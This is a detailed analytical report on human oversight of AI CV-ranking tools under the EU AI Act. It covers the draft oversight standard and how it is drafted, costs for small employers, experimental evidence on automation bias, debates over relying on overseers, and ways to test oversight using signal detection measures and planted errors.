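DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. It appears to have remained a draft in early December. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first AI Act standard the EU cited in its Official Journal was EN 18286, on quality management.

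Like the logging standard, the oversight standard would give firms a presumption of conformity only after the EU cites the final version. Firms could use another method, but they would have to justify it without the presumption. The presumption would probably not cover the employer's duties under Article 26, because the firm's design cannot be used to prove that the employer gave its recruiters enough time.

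### Who writes the standard

The standard will influence how carefully employers treat applicants, yet the public can see little of how the committee writes it. In an exchange with the European Commission (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 participants in the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. Companies are useful participants because they know what they can build, but they also benefit from requirements that are cheap to meet.

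A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had done too little to make the process open and accountable. According to an April 2026 letter from the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, the organisation objected that the public cannot see the committee's agendas, minutes or membership (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

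In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to do what it could to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. The suggestions do not bind the standards bodies, which are private organisations. Publishing the minutes would let outsiders see, for instance, who had argued for or against mandatory tests for automation bias.

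The general rules for standards may also change. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to cut the average time for developing a standard from about six years to four, increase transparency and help small firms take part, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). Parliament and the member states still have to consider it.

### Cost and small firms

The firm's oversight costs are mainly for design, testing and training material, and it can spread them over its customers. If better oversight controls cost €200,000, that is €200 per customer for a firm with 1,000 customers and €20,000 for a firm with ten. The employer pays for staff time on each vacancy. At five minutes per CV, reading all the applications for a vacancy with 500 applicants takes about 42 hours. Having a second person read every application would double that, while having them read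 only 100 borderline ones would add about eight hours.

Those 42 hours may be the time the employer hoped to save by buying the tool, which gives the employer an incentive to keep oversight superficial. Any calculation of the savings should subtract the time spent checking. More checking is the wrong remedy if recruiters constantly have to correct the tool. The EDPS advises against putting a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

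AESIA recommends a governance structure that includes managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, which is unrealistic for a company with 20 employees. It also expects deployers to identify which of the Act's requirements apply to their process and to run acceptance tests to confirm that the system supports those requirements. This approach suits a customer who commissions a system, but a small employer buying a finished product will depend heavily on the seller. Before buying, the employer could ask the seller for the training exercises, the recommended workload and the results of tests with recruiters.

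Articles 14 and 26 do not exempt small companies, but Article 14 allows measures in proportion to the risk and context. A company with a single HR employee could ask a manager from another department to be the second reviewer, or switch off automatic rejections and use the tool only to decide which CVs to read first.

Percentages from the guidance can also mislead a small employer. Suppose 2% of rejections are wrong. A company with 1,000 rejections has 20 wrong ones, and a random 10% sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. A company with 50 rejections has one wrong one, and a 10% sample of five has only a 10% chance of including it. The smaller company would do better to reread all 50 CVs, which takes about four hours.

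Buying the standard should be a minor expense by comparison. DIN sells the draft from €105.20, though a firm may need several standards. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, and the Commission's October proposal would make certain standards free to read. A small firm would still have to pay someone to understand and apply the standard.

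## Do human overseers catch the errors?

All of these arrangements depend on the recruiter noticing when a score is wrong. In experiments, people in similar positions accept a good deal of bad advice and reject a good deal of good advice. On average, a person and an AI system together do worse than the better of the two alone. But the results vary widely with the task and the person, and some changes to the set-up have helped.

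### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The experiment closest to the ranking tool comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to.

The applicants were real people, though the jobs and loans were artificial. Beforehand, 528 members of the public had solved as many sums as they could in five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and picked one from each pair. The researchers paid recruiters according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, and bankers according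 to how much one had repaid.

A group of 460 professionals chose without help. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 used a "generic" system that took both into account and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed neither system closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so the warning did not make them warier of it.

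Even such weak influence can affect a group. Suppose a tool always recommends the man when a man and a woman compete, and recruiters with no preference of their own follow it 55% of the time. Women then win 45% of these contests, which gives an impact ratio of 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

In the experiment, professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. The generic system increased the disadvantage for Italians, while the fair system left it roughly unchanged. The effect on gender is less clear. Gaudeul and colleagues write in their summary that the generic system introduced a bias against women, but in their detailed analysis they report that the bias against men was smaller with either system and reversed into a bias against women mainly when men were choosing.

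The professionals also lost money by overriding the AI. Recruiters with the generic system chose applicants who had solved 59.9 sums on average. If they had always followed its recommendation, the average would have been 64.8. Recruiters without AI averaged 59.1, about the same as choosing at random. The comparison may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers did not test their models on a separate group of applicants.

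*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a shorter paper on the same experiment, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. They overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences. But these preferences had about the same influence with AI as without it, so the fair system did not make their biases worse.

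Interviews with 13 of the participants help explain these choices. They thought they could judge an individual case better than an AI, especially "soft" qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted to know when they should override a recommendation and whether their past decisions had turned out well.

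The experiment shows that giving a person the final say does not reliably filter out a system's bias. It is weaker evidence about well-equipped overseers, because the professionals had no CVs to check the recommendations against. Adding up numbers is also a poor substitute for nursing.

Other experiments have found much stronger deference. *BiasLab* (2026) cites one in which people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates when they worked alone, but selected a racially biased AI's favourites up to 90% of the time when they saw its recommendations. The two results are hard to reconcile, though people may defer more when they see the candidates as equally good and have no strong preference of their own. An employer cannot take either 55% or 90% as the rate for its own recruiters.

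### Is the pair better than either alone?

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

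The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI produced a gain over both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person produced a loss compared with the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
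| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, an experienced nurse might improve the AI's ranking of nurses, while a recruiter who knows little about nursing might make it worse, for example by correcting five wrong scores but introducing errors into eight right ones.

The same team has since built a meta-analysis of generative AI studies that AI agents update automatically. Its October 2026 version, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The researchers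 checked only 30 papers at each step of the agents' work, so some results may be wrong, but the similarity to the earlier analysis makes the overall pattern more credible.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which doctors gained almost nothing from access to an AI tool that was better than they were at diagnosing the test cases. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

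These averages measure task performance, such as accuracy, but oversight has other purposes. An employer might accept a slightly less accurate ranking if its recruiters prevented serious discrimination. Most of the experiments also didn't study overseers in the AI Act's sense, since few participants had the specific job of finding a system's faults.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers can test whether people catch errors by planting some. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

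Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This gap is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

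The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors did worse with the flawed suggestions than they would have with none. Another experiment suggests this can happen. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped greatly but incorrect advice lowered accuracy well below its level without AI.

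Experience offers some protection. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
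|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well. An employer that watched its overseers only while the tool was working well could not tell the good ones from the poor ones. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

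*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) found less deference among future army officers. In the study, 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, had seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer after seeing advice from an AI system or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the question, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 young, university-educated members of the public. The totals appear to include trials with correct advice, so when the advice was wrong, both groups would have switched to it more often than these percentages suggest.

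The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). For the public, the two rates were almost identical.

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but they do not claim to have proved it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have little reason to reject anyone's advice. The public also took part three years earlier, in 2022. The result is therefore at least as consistent with the pattern in the meta-analyses as with a benefit from training in AI.

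### Fewer than one override in a hundred

Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, and their use of it provides a rare measurement of overrides in real work. The algorithm assigned 0 to 8 points to each piece of information about a person, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that it placed 2% of the unemployed in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

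AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by a group that investigates automated decisions, cites early statistics in which staff overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases.

*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) examines how frontline staff oversaw an algorithm that assigned unemployed people to profiles. If the algorithm put even 5 people in every 100 into the wrong profile, staff left at least four of those five there. Nobody knows the true error rate, partly because there is no agreed correct profile for an unemployed person. The better evidence is therefore the pressure on staff, who lacked time and feared their supervisors. This pressure suggests that many cases received no real review, which a laboratory experiment with attentive volunteers would probably not have revealed.

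### Why overseers miss errors

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of error that psychologists distinguish in automation bias. A person makes an error of commission when she follows incorrect advice, and an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a recruiter makes an error of commission if she rejects a good nurse because the tool gave the nurse 31 points, and an error of omission if she misses the tool's misreading of a CV because no warning appeared.

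Such reliance is sometimes a reasonable way to save time, as when a tool is right 95 times out of 100 and each skipped check saves five minutes. It becomes a problem when people rely on the tool just as much in cases where it is likely to be wrong.

Another mechanism is selective acceptance, where people take advice that agrees with what they already think. A recruiter who distrusts career breaks will accept a low score for an applicant who has one, and may look for reasons to raise the score of someone who resembles her. The Joint Research Centre's experiment showed signs of this. Its professionals tended to prefer applicants from their own country, and followed the generic system more often when its preferences matched theirs.

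A number can also sway people who had no strong view beforehand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, made them more racially disparate. It attributes this to people anchoring on the score.

Vigilance tends to fall when a system rarely fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A recruiter who reads 72 CVs a day from a tool with a 1% error rate will see fewer than one error a day on average. She may go for weeks without finding any, and she will probably start to check more quickly.

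Time pressure makes these problems worse, because checking is usually the easiest part of the job to skip. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction required extra work, and those who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer.

Loss of skill develops more slowly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle the hardest cases while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them. After three years without assessing a CV unaided, a recruiter may no longer be able to tell that a score is wrong. Hour-long experiments cannot measure this loss, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their pooled results do not show what happens to skills over time.

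### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green used earlier evidence of this kind to argue that oversight rules can do harm. The argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* runs roughly as follows:

1. Many policies let governments use algorithms for important decisions on condition that a person oversees them or has the final say.
2. This condition protects the public only if overseers can do what the policies expect, such as noticing errors and bias.
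3. The evidence shows that people generally cannot do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore gives much less protection than it promises.
5. It nevertheless makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable, so fewer people ask whether the government should use it at all.
6. When the algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on the overseer, who had little chance of preventing it, rather than on the agency or the vendor.

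The second step is hard to dispute. The newer experiments support a weaker version of the third. They show that overseers often miss errors, sometimes most of them, and that those who know the task well miss fewer. In one experiment, results ranged from 19.8% to 45.5% correct, so "people cannot oversee algorithms" would be too strong a conclusion.

The fifth and sixth steps are about how institutions behave, so experiments on individual judgement can't establish them. The Polish case fits the fifth step, since staff could formally make the final decision but almost never used that power. The sixth resembles what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an accident absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

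The argument applies only partly to the AI Act. Human oversight does not by itself make a high-risk system lawful, because the provider must also meet the requirements on data, accuracy and risk management. The argument applies better to Article 22 of the GDPR, because enough human involvement can take a decision outside that rule. An employer then has a reason to add a person to the process whether or not that person improves it.

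### Three answers to Green

Some researchers reply that oversight can work under the right conditions, such as the four that Sterz and colleagues set out. The experiments offer some support. People improved on the AI at identifying birds, a task they were good at, and very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as beginners. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, also ask how far an overseer is liable for her decisions.

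Under this reply, an employer can claim to have met such conditions without showing that its recruiters catch any errors. The reply also offers little help where the AI is already better than the available staff. Hiring overseers with more expertise might solve this for nurses' CVs, but it would cost more and might remove the reason for buying the tool.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, assumes that overseers will fail. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Laux proposes treating them somewhat as democracies treat officials. Democracies limit what each official can do and make others check it, rather than relying on finding officials who never abuse their power. For the ranking tool, this could mean that the recruiter must give reasons for her decisions, her oversight role ends after a year unless the employer renews it, and someone outside her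 department can examine both her overrides and her acceptances.

This makes it less important to find an ideal overseer. But the proposal draws on democratic theory rather than experiments, and the additional checkers, being human, may defer to the same score or to the recruiter. It would probably work best against mistakes that show up across many decisions, such as a recruiter overriding only in favour of applicants from her old university. It would do less for a single nurse whom everyone has overlooked.

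Green would require a public agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision in question and to present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it. Under such a rule, a city council that wanted the ranking tool would have to run a trial with recruiters and publish how many planted errors they caught, rather than just promise that recruiters would check the scores.

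This is the most convincing of the three answers, because it replaces a general dispute about human ability with a test of particular people and a particular tool. It is also compatible with the other two. However, the proof should include a comparison with the existing process. The Joint Research Centre's recruiters chose no better than chance without AI, and the professionals as a group had biases of their own. If a council rejects a tool because its oversight is imperfect, applicants still face untested human decisions that may be just as bad.

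### What has helped

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without them. Vaccaro and colleagues call that analysis exploratory because the two groups of experiments may differ in many other ways. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw a grade for each characteristic of every applicant, but the biased system still influenced them.

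Part of the answer may be how easily people can check an explanation. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier experiments as showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when verifying the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. If the ranking tool attributes a low score to finding only two years of experience, and highlights the line in the CV, the recruiter can see within seconds that it missed a second column. An explanation such as "weak match with successful applicants" gives her nothing to check and may only make the score more persuasive.

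Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which make people think before they accept an answer.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of a more elaborate remedy with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions for six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

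That is a useful gain, though the interval is wide. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the lights together, so it can't show which of them helped. The ratings came from three other language models, so these models did much of the error detection instead of the doctor. This works as long as the models make different mistakes. If all of them misread two-column CVs, the recruiter would see a green light beside a wrong score.

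The experiment on data labelling suggests a simpler improvement, which is to make correcting the tool's output as easy as accepting it. Dividing the work differently may also help. In the 2026 meta-analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding is also exploratory. For example, the tool could extract qualifications and dates while the recruiter judged whether an unusual career suited the job.

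General training and warnings look weaker. Twenty hours of AI training did not stop the doctors in Pakistan from following planted errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so they might have followed more without it. Practice on a tool's known failures, as in the EDPS checklist, seems more promising, but it is a recommendation rather than an experimental result.

### From the laboratory to the recruiter's desk

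The experiments on doctors, radiologists and personnel staff suggest that automation bias is not limited to inattentive students. But the size of the effect at work may be quite different from its size in the laboratory. Half of the cases in the trials with doctors contained planted errors, as did 30% of the later mammograms. Real tools usually fail less often, so trusting them would do less damage in total, but overseers would probably notice a smaller share of the errors.

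People may also use advice differently when they are responsible for real patients or applicants. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in actual care, in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of a patient before the consultation. Their notes did not differ detectably from those of doctors who had no chatbot, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial does not show whether the doctors would have caught any. People at work also face pressures that most experiments leave out, such as the Polish staff's fear of their supervisors.

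Language models write fluently, and a wrong answer in confident prose may be harder to doubt than a wrong number. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. The models are also improving quickly, and those now on sale have overtaken ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1. If the earlier pattern holds, people will add less to a system's accuracy the more it outperforms them.

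A more accurate tool can benefit applicants even if recruiters catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose today's tool misreads 5% of CVs and recruiters catch half of the errors, which leaves 2.5% of CVs misread. A better tool misreads 1%, and recruiters who have come to trust it catch only a fifth of the errors, which leaves 0.8%, so fewer people lose an interview. This reasoning does not apply to discrimination. A model that predicts employers' past choices more accurately may also reproduce their prejudices more accurately, and a recruiter who shares those prejudices will not recognise them as errors.

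## How can anyone show that human oversight works?

Published experiments involve other people using other tools, so they cannot prove that a particular employer's recruiters catch wrong scores. The software firm and the employer need their own evidence. They can check that the right arrangements are in place, or measure how many errors the recruiters catch.

### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range of ways to test compliance, with checklists at one end and experiments at the other. A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer knows that she may trust the output too much, whether she has adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could probably confirm all of this in a day, but the recruiter could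 still approve every wrong score. The list also has no natural end, since someone can always add another item, such as a maximum shift length.

In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers count how many errors the overseers notice and how many of their overrides are correct. Researchers can also compare designs, such as a screen that shows the CV beside the score and one that doesn't. Experiments come much closer to measuring what Article 14 is for. But they require people trained in user studies, reliable conclusions often need several studies, and the results may not hold in other settings. Recruiters who notice when the system misreads nurses' CVs might do much worse with engineers' CVs.

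Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. Combining them makes sense, but this trigger would miss the worst cases, where the auditor ticks every box but the recruiter catches nothing, because the checklist result would look clear. It would be better to use the checklist to reject arrangements that cannot work, such as one in which recruiters never see the CVs, and then test the rest. The firm could run one large experiment on its screen design, and each employer could run a small test on its own staff. Standards bodies could also turn findings that hold across many studies into checklist items, which would help companies too small to run experiments.

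Whoever runs a test should set the pass mark beforehand. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, a company could later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible one.

### Hits and false overrides

An experiment also needs a measure of success. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory, a way of describing how well someone picks out a signal from noise. Here the signal is a wrong output. Suppose the ranking tool scores 1,000 CVs and gets 50 of them wrong:

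| | Recruiter overrides | Recruiter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong scores | 30 | 20 |
| 950 right scores | 95 | 855 |

The hit rate H is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, here 30/50 or 60%. The false override rate F is the share of right outputs that she overrides, here 95/950 or 10%.

Two further numbers separate her skill from her caution. Sensitivity, written d′, describes how well she can tell wrong scores from right ones. The threshold c describes how much evidence of an error she needs before she steps in. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle:

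d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.53

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (0.25 − 1.28) ≈ 0.51

A d′ of 0 would mean she cannot tell wrong scores from right ones at all. A positive c means she leans towards leaving scores alone.

### When checking adds errors

This recruiter increases the number of wrong scores from 50 to 115, even though she catches most of the tool's errors and leaves nine out of ten right scores alone. She misses 20 of the 50 wrong scores and makes 95 right ones wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can introduce errors of their own. This happens easily when the tool's errors are rare, because there are so many right scores that an overseer can wrongly change.

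Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong. For each output, her checking removes pH errors on average and adds (1 − p)F. It reduces the total only if

pH > (1 − p)F, or H/F > (1 − p)/p

With p at 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05 = 19, but her ratio is only 6. With a hit rate of 60%, she would have to keep her false override rate below about 3.2%.

The condition treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they may not be. If a missed error costs a and a spoiled right score costs b, the condition becomes

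H/F > (1 − p)/p × b/a

Suppose it is ten times worse for a qualified nurse to lose an interview than for the employer to interview someone unsuitable. The required ratio then falls to 1.9, which the recruiter easily meets. Her review reduces the harm, in units of b, from 500 to 295 (20 × 10 + 95). It would leave the total harm unchanged if a missed error were about 3.2 times as bad as a spoiled score.

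It therefore matters a great deal who decides how much weight to give a missed error relative to a false override. The rejected applicant bears most of the harm from a missed error, while the employer pays for the extra interview after a false override, so an employer may be tempted to give missed errors too little weight. A false override can also hurt an applicant, because if there are only ten interview places, moving one person up the list pushes another off it.

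This assumes that the recruiter correctly fixes every error she notices. She does if the output is yes or no, because reversing a wrong answer gives the right one, but she may not if the output is a score. If she notices 30 wrong scores but replaces 10 of them with other wrong scores, 125 errors remain instead of 115. If only a share r of her corrections are right, the ratio she needs rises from 19 to 19/r.

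### Skill or caution

The recruiter could try to help by intervening less often. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the standard result that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, how sensitive the detector is, and how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad and her sensitivity stays at 1.53, her best threshold is about 1.9. She would then catch about 6 of the 50 errors and change 3 or 4 right scores to wrong ones, leaving about 47 errors. She would no longer make the results worse overall, but she would improve them only slightly. These figures assume that the evidence she sees follows two normal curves of equal width, one for right scores and one for wrong ones.

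Better information could help much more. If showing the CV beside the score raised her sensitivity to about 2.6, she could catch 60% of the errors while wrongly changing only 1% of the correct scores. About 30 errors would remain. But if a missed error is ten times as harmful, her current threshold is close to the best one, and telling her to intervene less often would be a mistake.

Overall accuracy can hide such differences. A recruiter who never overrides the AI leaves 50 wrong scores. One who corrects 40 errors but changes 40 right scores to wrong ones also leaves 50, but 40 of those errors affect different applicants. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a similar effect among 290 people who judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore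 the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but the amount of evidence they needed to accept one was no different. Judging word sets is very different from hiring, so the size of the shift may not carry over.

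### What an override rate shows

Employers can most easily count overrides, because the tool records them. The recruiter in the example overrode 125 of 1,000 scores, or 12.5%. Other recruiters could reach the same rate with very different results:

| Recruiter | Errors caught | Right scores spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| One who overrides at random | about 6 | about 119 | about 163 |
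| One who catches every error | 50 | 75 | 75 |

The override rate is more useful when compared with the tool's measured error rate. If the tool gets 50 scores wrong and a recruiter overrides only 10, she has missed at least 40 errors. If she overrides more than 100, she must be overriding more correct scores than wrong ones, even if she catches all 50 errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers AI in software development, uses this comparison as an indicator and concludes that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That conclusion is fair over thousands of cases but too harsh over a few. With an error rate of 1%, a batch of 50 CVs has a 61% chance of containing no errors.

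*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases, because a high rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. The reviewer has to read accepted scores as well as overrides. If she read only the 125 overrides, she would learn that 30 were justified, but she would not find the 20 errors the recruiter missed.

### Planting errors

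To measure H directly, someone has to know which outputs are wrong. The simplest way is to plant errors. For the ranking tool, a test might work like this:

1. The employer prepares 250 invented CVs, and two experienced people agree on the correct score for each.
2. It gives 200 of them the correct score. For the other 50, it imitates known faults, for example by leaving out the second column or a foreign degree.
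3. It mixes five test CVs, one of them with a planted error, into the recruiter's normal work each day for 50 working days.
4. It counts how many planted errors she overrides, and how many of the 200 correct scores.

Suppose she catches 30 of the 50 errors. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval gives

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.6 ± 0.136

H therefore lies roughly between 46% and 74%. Narrowing this range to five points either side of the estimate would take about 370 planted errors. If she also overrides 20 of the 200 correct scores, F lies between about 6% and 14%.

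These figures are rough, but they are enough to show that her checking does not reduce the number of errors. At a hit rate of 74%, F would have to be below 3.9% for it to do so, and F is clearly higher. Showing that she helps would be harder. At a hit rate of 46%, F would have to be below 2.4%. To show that by the rule of three, she would need to review about 125 correct scores without overriding any of them.

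A test of oversight needs correct cases as well as errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in recommendations and had five language models check them. Together the models caught over 99% of the errors. But one model also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when each came with a detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked it. That model would have scored almost full marks on a test without correct cases.

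An average can also hide a weakness. The 30 errors caught might include all 25 with a missing column but only 5 of the 25 with a missing degree. Planted errors also test only for kinds of fault that someone has already thought of. The employer should therefore also have someone re-judge a random sample of real CVs without seeing the tool's score or the recruiter's decision. At five minutes each, 300 CVs would take 25 hours.

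A test of human oversight should place deliberate errors where review is likely to be weakest. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes hiring processes in which a manager carefully considers the successful candidate but rejects a low scorer with one click. A test that used only high scores would not detect the lack of review for low scorers.

### Would she behave the same way in real work?

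Airports already test their security screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2020, the X-ray machine may not alert screeners beforehand, but must show them afterwards whether they caught or missed the image. It must store each screener's results for at least 12 months, and the authority must regularly check that the images are realistic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes similar tests for people who review the work of AI agents. It gives the example of American medical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator already knows alongside those of real patients.

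Realistic test images are hard to make, even with this much experience. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from one European airport. After a correction for how the researchers had picked the images, 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted images, but they may have caught some because the images looked fake. Reviewers could likewise recognise a planted CV as fake if it came from a hospital that doesn't exist. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* accepts that such tests probably overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

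The share of errors in a test also affects its results. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises studies in which people's hit and false-alarm rates were both lower when 2% of images contained a target than when 50% did. A one-hour test in which half of the scores are wrong is therefore likely to overstate both H and F, while planting one error a day changes the recruiter's normal work only slightly.

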